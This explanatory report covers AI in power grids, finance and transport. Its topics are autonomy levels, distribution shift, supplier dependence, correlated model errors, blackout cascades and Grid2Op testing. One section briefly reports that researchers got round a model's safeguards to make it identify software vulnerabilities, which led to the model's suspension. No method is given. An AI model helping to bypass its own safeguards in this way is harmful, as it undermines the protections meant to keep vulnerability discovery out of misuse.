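# AI in critical infrastructure: behaviour under stress, catastrophic losses and safety assurance

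## What AI does in power grids, financial networks and transport

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, payments and transport. Computers have run much of it for decades. A relay disconnects an overloaded power line, a bank's software checks a payment against a limit, and railway signalling keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. These systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds programs whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Operators use them to forecast demand, spot anomalies and process large numbers of requests, and in a few places the programs issue commands directly.

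In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) trace the use of AI to scan security logs back to the 1990s. They found much less AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, and attribute the slow uptake partly to fear of causing errors. Based on what US agencies had reported up to 2024, they knew of no explicit example of generative AI, which produces text or code, in operational technology. By 2026, California's grid operator was using generative AI, though not to control equipment directly.

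People often group the risks of using AI to run infrastructure with other AI-related risks to it. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) summarises US Department of Homeland Security guidelines, which list attacks using AI, vulnerabilities due to AI, and failures from AI implementation. Someone deciding whether to put a system into service is mainly asking about implementation failures, in which the owner's own system gives a wrong forecast, bad advice or a harmful command. Vulnerabilities also matter when an intruder's false data lead the system to a wrong decision. A criminal who writes malware with a chatbot is a danger to a power company whether or not the company uses any AI. Data centres strain the grid because they use so much electricity, whatever computing they do.

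### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

The harm an AI system can do depends heavily on what it is allowed to do without human approval. It might only advise, leaving a person to decide and act. It might prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. Or it might act on its own, with people checking afterwards or stepping in when something looks wrong.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which balances electricity supply and demand for 80% of the state, uses AI to advise its staff. Companies must request permission to take a generator or power line out of service, and CAISO's reliability staff, who cover much of the western United States, receive more than 700 new requests a day. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported the start of a trial in July 2025. Khuhro,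 in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes the system as live in 2026. It consists of several agents, which are programs that use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out tasks in several steps. One agent reviews 500 or more next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, compares them with past outages and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO, and he discusses the time saved in detail but doesn't report how many dangerous outages the agents missed.

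*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations that help control-room staff decide faster. Argonne National Laboratory also intends GridMind, its language-model agent for running grid studies, to support operators, but the agent is still at the research stage.

Switzerland has gone further and automated the balancing of its grid. Generation must match consumption from moment to moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz, and the national operator, Swissgrid, corrects any difference with what it calls control energy. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how a program named Optimizer Autopilot took over this job between January and May 2025. It predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need, then selects and activates the cheapest offers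 itself. Staff regularly check the results.

Swissgrid's Optimizer began as an advisory tool, but the control room hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase usage and later fed the recommendations directly into operations. It therefore moved from advice to action at least partly because people weren't taking the advice. Swissgrid may well have a record of the Optimizer making safe decisions under pressure, but Steiner, who works in the company's communications department, doesn't give one.

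Automated transport does not always use AI. Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since 1998, on conventional control software. On the road, learned systems do drive cars on their own. In 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, carried paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in cars with nobody at the wheel. For rail and air traffic control, *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a European research project hopes to get from AI, including live management of train traffic, better flight paths and earlier detection of hazards. People from the Swiss and German railways contributed, which suggests real interest, but the paper describes research plans and is not evidence that any railway lets AI direct its trains.

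### How common each level is

Of the three sectors, only finance has usable numbers. The most recent come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown. About 80% used agents to support decisions, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The groups overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent.

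The 46% matters more to the question of who acts alone than the 2%, about two firms, that made headlines. An agent that executes actions within set rules need not wait for anyone. Swissgrid's autopilot would probably belong in this group too, because its task is narrow and nobody approves each step. Whether that is alarming depends on the action. Most of what British firms have handed over looks mild. Agents for office productivity and coding are the most common, and 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even within the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying *Financial Times* reporting.

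These figures are based on what firms told their regulators about themselves, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that they describe the participants, not the whole sector. Ten large firms account for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The percentages of firms also do not show how many decisions the agents make.

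Comparing results over time is even harder. The share of firms using AI rose from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) to 86% two years later, but the mix of respondents and the questions changed in between. Both surveys also gave a figure of 2% for autonomy, but the 2024 figure is the share of *use cases* that involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack, a technology news site, while the 2026 figure is a share of *firms*.

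Data on AI use in finance are no better in other countries. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Fewer than half of the authorities that replied collect data on AI every year, and none collect it more often. The authorities define AI differently, and firms differ on whether to call a purchased model that they have modified "third-party" or their own. Where surveys are voluntary, the firms that answer may not be representative. The FSB's impression in October 2025 was that generative AI had limited use in critical functions so far, and the data probably don't support a firmer conclusion.

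Even this much is missing for grids and transport. Crichton and colleagues found that official US reports often left unclear what type of AI an operator had, or whether a listed use was running or merely possible. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) draws on a survey of 110 experts, but the survey covered where machine learning could help, not how many control rooms have it. The named deployments show that AI acts alone in at least one national grid, but not how rare that is.

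### How learned systems differ from conventional control software

A conventional protection rule might open a breaker if the current in a line stays above a set limit for ten seconds. An engineer can read the rule, work out what it will do for any current, and dispute the limit. Grid operators also run physics-based simulations, for instance to check whether the grid would survive a contingency, the sudden loss of a component such as a power line. The equations may be approximate, but they still hold in conditions the grid has never experienced.

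A forecasting model contains numbers, sometimes millions of them, instead of such a rule. A training program adjusts these numbers until the model's output is close to past records. Training usually aims for a small average error, which does not require the model to represent the physics correctly.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn the most reward. Mussi and colleagues give the standard formal description. At each time step *t* the agent observes the state of its surroundings, *s*ₜ, and chooses an action, *a*ₜ. The surroundings move to a new state and return a reward, *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

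E[*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*(*s*_H, *a*_H)]

where *H* is the number of steps in the planning period. On a grid the state might be the flows on every line, an action might be to switch one of them, and the reward might fall whenever a line overloads. The word "expected" hides a difficulty. Suppose a blackout costs 1,000 points and a certain habit of the agent causes one in 100,000 training runs. The habit lowers the expected total by 0.01 points, so the agent will keep it if it earns slightly more than that on ordinary days. Designers can raise the penalty, but the agent still has to meet the situation in the simulator often enough to learn from it. In service there is a further problem, because the agent sees only measurements, and some of those may be wrong.

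Language-model agents usually rest on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many organisations build their own applications. They are more flexible than the other two kinds, but they fail in stranger ways. Khuhro reports that Alex Anderson, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found that the models contain a lot of general knowledge about power systems but invent categories of data that don't exist and sometimes fail to follow instructions. Anderson's remedy is to let the language model plan the steps and leave the calculation to conventional software. The agent calls an ordinary power-flow program, then repeats the contingency check on the proposed action before recommending it. This division seems sensible, though it depends on the agent giving the program the right problem and up-to-date data.

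### Why a model that passed its tests can fail under stress

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an AI system was trained on and those in which it is used. In an invented example, a grid operator uses records of summer afternoons between 24 °C and 34 °C to forecast demand from temperature. Model A is a straight line, 20 + 0.5*x* gigawatts (GW), where *x* is the number of degrees above 24 °C. Model B is a curve, 20 + 0.3*x* + 0.02*x*² GW. Both give 20 GW at 24 °C and 25 GW at 34 °C. The operator tests both models on three days kept out of the training data, and then a heatwave arrives.

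| Temperature | Actual demand (GW) | Model A (GW) | Model B (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 °C | 20.84 | 21.00 | 20.68 |
| 29 °C | 22.25 | 22.50 | 22.00 |
| 32 °C | 23.84 | 24.00 | 23.68 |
| 42 °C | not yet known | 29.00 | 31.88 |

Each model's average error on the test days is 0.19 GW, less than 1% of demand, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. At 42 °C their forecasts differ by 2.88 GW, about fifteen times that error. If the operator relies on A, keeps 1.5 GW in reserve, and demand follows B, the grid will be about 1.4 GW short on the hottest afternoon in its records. B could also be wrong, because demand might level off once every air conditioner is running. Another common type of model, built from decision trees, averages the most similar days in its records, so it would still forecast roughly 25 GW at 42 °C, and the same at 50 °C.

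Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Several models fit the data equally well but give different outputs in conditions the data don't cover. An operator can therefore run A and B side by side and treat a widening gap between their outputs as a warning. Agreement is less informative, since two models trained on the same records can both be wrong.

Collecting more ordinary data is of limited help. Five years of hourly records contain about 43,800 hours, yet an event with a one-in-twenty chance of happening in any year has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of never appearing in them. The usual test score also barely reflects this gap, because an error of 3 GW that lasts ten hours adds only about 0.003 GW to the average error over a year.

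Real stress also changes many inputs at once. In a heatwave, demand rises, hot lines can carry less power, power plants trip and sensors fail. Each reading may be within the range of the model's training data even though the combination is new. The grid also has the least spare capacity at these times, so one bad decision can more easily start a cascade, in which each failure makes the next more likely.

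Grid engineers know about the problem. At the 2026 panel that Khuhro describes, the audience asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel advised comparing AI with classical methods, validating it separately for each use and grid area, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. This is good advice for ordinary errors, but it helps less with the heatwave, because a classical statistical forecast fitted to the same mild summers has the same blind spot, and the person in the loop may never have seen 42 °C either.

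### Whether an AI decision has already caused a large failure

The public record is too poor to show whether AI decisions in these systems have been safe. In 2024 Crichton and colleagues were still asking for clarity on what counts as an AI incident, which incidents operators should report, and whether the existing channels for reporting cyber incidents were adequate. Financial authorities mostly rely on general monitoring of operational incidents, and the FSB warns that AI-specific events are hard to identify this way. According to Legal 500, Britain's FCA confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Until such reports accumulate, the lack of a well-known disaster is weak evidence of safety.

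In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, but that software was conventional code, not AI. To attribute a failure to an AI decision, an investigator would need a record of the system's output, proof that a person or program acted on it, and good reason to think that a different output would have prevented the failure. The first two should be fairly easy to get for a system like Swissgrid's, which issues the commands itself, but much harder for one like CAISO's, whose output goes to a human reviewer. If the reviewer approves a dangerous outage because the nightly report contained no warning, the reviewer has made the decision, and investigators may well attribute the accident to human error.

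## Tracing what depends on an AI system and how its errors could spread

Before putting an AI system into service, its owner can trace how a wrong output could lead to damage, as an investigator would have to do after an accident. For each AI function, the owner records the inputs, the actions the function may take, the time between a wrong output and harm, the fallback, and the suppliers. A fallback is the simpler mode of operation that takes over when the AI system is wrong, uncertain or unavailable. The suppliers listed should include the developer of the underlying model and the cloud company whose computers run it.

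An invented electricity company might write these three entries:

| | Demand forecast | Battery control | Review of outage requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Weather service, meter records | Grid frequency, prices, the demand forecast | Request forms, past outages |
| Permitted actions | Advises staff who schedule power plants | Charges and discharges without approval | Flags requests for staff to approve or refuse |
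| Time from error to harm | Hours | Seconds to minutes | A day or more |
| Fallback | Older statistical forecast | Fixed rule on a local controller | Staff read every request |
| Suppliers | Own model, cloud A | Vendor's model, cloud A | Vendor's application, another company's foundation model, cloud A |

Most of the unexpected risks emerge from comparing the columns. The first column shows that staff would have hours to correct an error in the demand forecast, but the battery controller uses that forecast as an input, so the error can reach the batteries within minutes. All three functions also run on cloud A. If it fails during a heatwave, the company loses all three at once, and teams that each planned to work manually may be relying on the same few people.

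A person can serve as the fallback only if there is enough time to act between the error and the harm. Nobody can review a battery command that does its damage in ten seconds. Even when there is a day to act, there may be too much work for one person. CAISO's agent reviews 500 or more requests in a night, and if each took a person five minutes, the work would take at least 41 hours. The entry should therefore state how many trained people the fallback needs and whether the company still employs them.

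The owner also has to plan separately for missing outputs and wrong ones. Staff notice when a forecast is missing, but they may not notice an error in one that arrives on time and in the usual format. The entry should therefore list a measurement that would reveal the error, such as the gap between forecast and actual demand an hour later, and the person who monitors it.

### Finding the suppliers

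Outsiders can't compile this inventory on a company's behalf. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper from CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum write that an automated scan from outside can establish that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. One customer may have it summarise meetings while another has it review power-line outages. They suggest asking how widely the company has deployed the AI, which other systems it may connect to, whether a third party set it up, and whether what happens inside the network matches the company's own rules. They also expect many honest answers to be incomplete or soon out of date. CyberCube sells risk analysis and so has an interest in closer monitoring, but a yearly questionnaire would indeed miss a connection that an engineer added after the company filled it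 in.

The suppliers behind the vendor are harder to see. The FSB divides the supply chain of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the application that staff use. A bank may have a contract only with the maker of the application. In October 2025 the FSB proposed indicators for judging how dangerous such a dependency is:

- **Criticality** is the damage a failure would do. A firm can list the AI services that support its critical operations and check whether they appear in its recovery plans.
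- **Concentration** is the reliance on one supplier or a few. The FSB would count the critical services that depend on a single provider, or on several closely connected ones.
- **Substitutability** is how easily another supplier could take over. The evidence includes the cost of switching, the time it takes and the number of competitors.

The FSB wrote these for financial authorities, but an electricity company could use them too. The most important comparison is between the time needed to switch vendors and the time the fallback can last. If replacing a vendor takes six months and staff can work by hand for only a week, the company has a problem, however reliable the vendor has been. Adding suppliers doesn't always solve it, because having too many can make the infrastructure hard to manage, as the FSB also warns.

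British finance has the best figures on concentration, though they are two years old. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, third parties had implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18%, and the top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of the cloud providers named. Firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material, but these were self-assessments. A 2025 FSB survey of financial authorities found little evidence that any of them were examining substitutability in depth.

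### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to a model they all shared, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released it on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model was therefore unavailable for 19 days, somewhat longer than the title of Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)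 suggests. Anthropic promised to restore access as quickly as possible for customers using the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, but gave no date.

The government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round the model's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities. No technical fault caused the loss, so a customer could have studied Anthropic's record of outages for years without foreseeing it. Buying the same model through two cloud companies wouldn't have helped either, because the order applied to the model itself. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer that had already tested one of them could switch to it the same evening. That plan would fail if an order or a bankruptcy stopped the whole company.

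When the model returned, Anthropic had also added a stricter classifier, a smaller program that screens requests. Anthropic said the new classifier would block more harmless coding and debugging work than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notifies the user. A company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would therefore have to test again, including the cases where Opus 4.8 answers instead.

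The suspension is a poor guide to how much damage such a loss could do, because few companies can have built anything critical on a model that was three days old. A similar order against a model that hundreds of control rooms had used for two years would be much more serious. For planning, the useful facts are that the suspension came without notice and lasted nearly three weeks.

### Whether a second model is an independent backup

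A backup model from another company works well when the first model becomes unavailable, but less well when the first model is wrong, because the second often makes the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often language models make the same mistakes. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, the study checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. The models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models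 from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who pairs the two best models on the market may therefore get less protection against shared errors than expected.

Suppose a control room uses a second model as a check and raises an alarm whenever the two disagree. Suppose also that both models answer the same 100 questions wrongly, and that each question has three wrong options. About 33 of these errors would pass without an alarm if the models' mistakes were unrelated, compared with 60 at the rate of agreement in the first dataset.

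Voting among many models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting doesn't identify which model is right.

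Some of this agreement comes from bad exam questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did on six others, but the paper attributes agreement of this kind to flaws in the test. The true rates of shared error are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones. All three studies also used language models on written questions, so their percentages don't transfer to a demand forecast or a battery controller. The results still make it a bad default to assume that two systems' errors are independent. An operator can measure the overlap by running both systems on its own past cases with known outcomes and counting the ones that both get wrong. Insurers care about the same number, since one shared error could bring claims from many customers at once.

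### How a small error uses up a safety margin

The effects of one wrong action can also spread physically through a power grid. Suppose three parallel lines supply a city, each with a capacity of 100 units and a normal load of 60. If one line trips, the other two take over its load and carry 90 each, so the city's power supply continues uninterrupted.

Now the grid company installs an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest way to run the network. It brings in more cheap power from far away, which saves money every day and raises the load to 70 units per line. Each line is still well below its limit, but the network no longer has enough spare capacity for the one day in a thousand when a line trips. On that day, the other two lines have to carry all 210 units, or 105 each. Both overload, and if protection equipment disconnects them, the city loses power.

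Grid operators run contingency checks to prevent this, and a competent designer would build the check into the optimiser. The highest safe load is then 66.7 units per line, because three lines at that level carry 200 in total, the most that two lines can carry if the third fails. An optimiser that saves a little on every extra unit will tend to run the lines close to that limit, for example at 66. If real flows are then 2% higher than forecast, the loss of one line puts about 101 units on each of the others. At the old load of 60, flows would have to exceed the forecast by more than 11% to cause the same overload. A reviewer should therefore check how large the forecast errors are on bad days, as well as whether the optimiser respects the limit.

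In larger networks, the risk of a cascading failure can also rise sharply as loading increases. Dobson, Carreras and Newman, in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, describe evidence from abstract models and power system models of a critical loading at which this happens. Savings from heavier loading grow gradually, so they don't show how close a network is to that point.

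### How far one failure spreads

A branching model describes what happens after the first failure. Suppose each failure triggers *r* more on average. The first failure causes *r* others, those cause *r*² in the next round, and so on. When *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average total of 2 failures, and with *r* = 0.9 it leads to 10. If *r* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, and the cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail. The same increase in *r* adds far more failures when *r* is already high. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the expected total from 1.7 to 2, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10. A small loss of margin may therefore do little harm to a lightly loaded grid but a lot to a stressed one.

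Engineers can estimate *r* from ordinary maintenance records. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) analysed 10,942 automatic line outages recorded over 14 years by a large North American utility. They treated outages less than an hour apart as one cascade and split each cascade into rounds at gaps of more than a minute. On average, 0.28 further outages followed each outage, which gives an expected total of about 1.4 outages per initial outage, including the initial one. In 84% of cascades, no outages followed the first round.

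Each outage was followed by an average of 0.13 further outages in cascades without weather-related outages and 0.55 in cascades with them, so the expected total per initial outage rises from about 1.15 to 2.2. Part of this increase reflects the method, which looks only at timing. When a storm brings down two unconnected lines twenty minutes apart, the method counts the second outage as a consequence of the first. The distinction matters for understanding the cause, but the control room has lost two lines in either case.

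The same records show that two lines failed at once in 8.4% of the initial events. A planner who assumed that lines fail independently would expect at most 0.2%. Just over half of the pairs met at the same substation, where a single fault can disconnect both lines.

### What the record of blackout sizes shows

If most cascades stop at once, a company might hope that large blackouts are too rare to plan for. The historical record is against this. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed reportable blackouts from 1984 to 2006. They found a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very large event falls slowly as size increases. Above a certain size, the chance that a blackout exceeds *x* megawatts was roughly proportional to

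*x*^(−α)

with α close to 1 in the western grid (0.98, give or take 0.10). When α is 1, a blackout ten times larger is ten times rarer. In a distribution with a thin tail, each extra 1,000 megawatts might make a blackout ten times rarer, and one of 10,000 megawatts would then be a billion times rarer than one of 1,000.

Because a blackout's cost rises at least in proportion to its size, an α near 1 means that the rare large blackouts cost at least as much in the long run as the more frequent smaller ones. Carreras and his colleagues estimated that in the western grid, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried more risk than medium-sized ones. However, the western record contains only 185 blackouts, and they had to correct the sizes of four of the largest. The curve also fitted the eastern grid poorly.

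Heavy tails also appear in local networks. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, counted 558 events with ten or more line outages over six years at a utility in the north-eastern United States. The largest event had 1,540 outages, and they roughly estimate that the largest possible one would have 5,000. A few giant events dominate an index based on the plain sum of outages, so they calculate that the utility would need more than 11 years of data to measure it to within about 10%. Taking logarithms of the event sizes cuts this to about two years, but the index then no longer measures the total number of outages directly. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) adds that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet.

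A year with few outages is therefore weak evidence that an AI system has made the grid safer. The system may have prevented dozens of small outages without affecting the large ones, or it might even have made large ones more likely. Carreras and colleagues warn that some measures against small blackouts increase the probability of large ones, sometimes after a delay.

Researchers disagree about what causes the heavy tail in blackout sizes. One explanation is self-organised criticality, in which companies load the grid more heavily as demand grows, upgrade it after a blackout, and so keep it near the point where large cascades become likely. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation, in which the size of a blackout follows the size of the city that loses power, and a few cities are enormous. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues reviewed blackout data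 from several countries in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) and concluded that nobody has yet fully explained the pattern. If self-organised criticality is right, companies will probably fill whatever capacity an optimiser frees, and the risk will return. If city sizes are the main cause, planners should worry more about how many people depend on the same few lines.

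### Complexity, tight coupling and linked networks

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and came to think that such failures depend more on a system's design than on the competence of its staff. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that there is little time to intervene, and there is little spare capacity to absorb a mistake. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful its operators are, and that extra safety devices can add interactions of their own. He also saw a conflict in managing such a system, because complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to work out what is wrong, while tight coupling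 calls for strict procedures that everyone follows at once.

Perrow considered power grids tightly coupled but not especially complex. AI could make them more complex. The battery controller in the table depends on a forecast that another team maintains, and both depend on the same cloud, which is the kind of hidden interaction Perrow had in mind. Researchers at Berkeley later objected that some hazardous organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run for years with very few accidents. Perrow also gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so a company can't use his theory to decide whether a particular system is acceptable. The theory is more useful as a reason to look for hidden connections and to keep some slack.

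The branching model can show what a connection between two systems does to the total. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends it to several types of failure that trigger one another. In an invented case, each power-line failure causes 0.5 more line failures on average, and each control-computer failure causes 0.5 more computer failures. Separately, each system turns one failure into 2. Now connect them, so that each line failure also causes 0.3 computer failures and each computer failure also causes 0.5 line failures. If *L* is the expected total after one line failure and *C* the expected total after one computer failure, then

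*L* = 1 + 0.5*L* + 0.3*C*

*C* = 1 + 0.5*L* + 0.5*C*

The solution is *L* = 8 and *C* = 10. Two systems that looked safe to their separate owners have four or five times as many failures when they depend on each other.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) found a more abrupt effect in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their example was the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power stations and the communication network that controlled them disabled each other. In their model, every node in one network depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected part of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network disables their partners in the second. This may cut off more nodes in the second network, which disables their partners in the first. In a single random network with an average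 of four links per node, a large connected part survives until about 75% of the nodes are removed, whereas two such networks that depend on each other collapse completely after a loss of about 39%.

### Why abstract models can mislead, and what RAND found with one

That 39% is not a reliable estimate for a real grid. When a line trips, its load moves to all the remaining paths according to their electrical properties, so the next overload may be hundreds of kilometres away rather than on a neighbouring line. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* criticises analytic models of blackout size for leaving out this flow of power. The omission can even reverse a conclusion. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared models like Buldyrev's with more detailed ones of a power grid and its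 communication system. In most of the detailed models, closer links between the two made the grid less vulnerable, because better communication let operators respond while a cascade was under way.

*Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) argues that modelling cascades approximately is better than leaving them out. That seems right for early screening, which aims to find the connections that deserve attention. A decision about a particular AI system needs a simulation with realistic power flows. The simulation should include both the help the system gives during an emergency and the damage it could do.

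The same caution applies to the most direct attempt to model how AI spreads through a grid. Tapia and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, adapted an existing game in which some players generate electricity and others buy it for consumers. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff, and everyone loses when supply and demand don't match. At each step, the program cuts some players off from the network and lets one player change its decision. The researchers then gave some players abilities that AI might provide, such as faster or more reliable decisions, and tracked the total benefit to all players.

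The only AI ability that caused lasting trouble was letting some players consider more options and information than others. A grid with too many of these players could settle into a worse state and stay there. Players without AI seemed to slow the effect of bad decisions, so the grid did better with a mixture of both. The researchers name three conditions for the problem: the AI's choices have no limits, a large share of operators use it, and it sometimes makes inefficient decisions. They suggest restricting what the AI may choose or keeping it away from critical parts of the grid.

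This working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. It tests one algorithm, and its worse state is an economic loss, which need not involve a blackout. Still, it raises a difficulty for anyone who approves AI systems one at a time. The first few may perform well because most of their neighbours still work the old way, so their record is weak evidence of how the same system will behave once everyone has it.

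## Testing AI for power-grid control under outages and bad data

A few years of good performance is little evidence of how an AI system will handle a rare emergency, and grid companies will not cause a real blackout to test it. Researchers therefore simulate emergencies by disconnecting lines or corrupting measurements, and record how the AI system responds. Much of this work tests how well AI systems keep power lines from overloading.

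### How operators relieve an overloaded line

Every power line has a limit on the current it can carry without overheating. A line's loading is its current divided by this limit. A line that carries 900 amperes and has a limit of 1,000 has a loading of 0.9, or 90%. If the loading stays above 1 for too long, protection equipment disconnects the line, which can start a cascade.

One remedy is switching, which changes the paths power can take. The operator can disconnect a line, reconnect one, or split a substation. Inside a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal conductors called busbars. When they all share one busbar, power can pass from any line to any other. If the operator splits the substation by moving two lines to a second busbar, power can no longer pass directly between those two lines and the others, so it has to take another route.

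Switching is cheap because no power station has to change its output, but there are many options. Each connection can go on either busbar, so a substation with ten connections has 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements, or 512 if swapping the two busbars doesn't count as a new arrangement. A person can't compare them all while a line is overheating, which is the main reason researchers have tried reinforcement learning for switching.

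The more expensive remedy is redispatch, in which the operator pays one power station to produce more and another to produce less. The operator can also charge or discharge batteries, or curtail wind and solar farms so that they produce less than the weather allows. These actions must leave enough spare capacity for contingencies.

### How a test in Grid2Op runs

Grid2Op is open-source software that turns power-grid control into a kind of game. It comes from RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, and is the basis of a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which attracted more than 300 participants.

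Each scenario lasts one week, divided into 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step the agent receives data on the whole grid, including the flow on each line, the power each generator produces and the power each customer uses. It then selects an action or does nothing. It can first simulate an action on the current state of the grid. Grid2Op applies the choice, advances supply and demand by five minutes and calculates the new flows.

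Planned maintenance removes some lines for hours at a time. A simple program called the opponent also disconnects heavily loaded lines at random moments. The agent has to wait before it can reconnect them, and it can't keep switching the same equipment. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2026 competition for its tests. In that competition, a line trips if it is overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or at once if it carries more than twice its limit. Under the 2020 rules, the scenario ended as soon as any customer lost supply.

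The 2020 competition scored agents from −100, for an immediate blackout, to 100. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than one that never acted, and 80 if it got through the week without a blackout. It could earn the last 20 points by cutting operating costs, but no agent earned any of them. The 2026 competition bases a fifth of the score on renewable energy use, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

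Most agents do nothing for most of the week. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces this to an entry in the first competition, held in 2019, that acted only when a line came close to its limit. All later solutions adopted this rule. A quiet week therefore mainly tests whether the agent leaves the grid alone.

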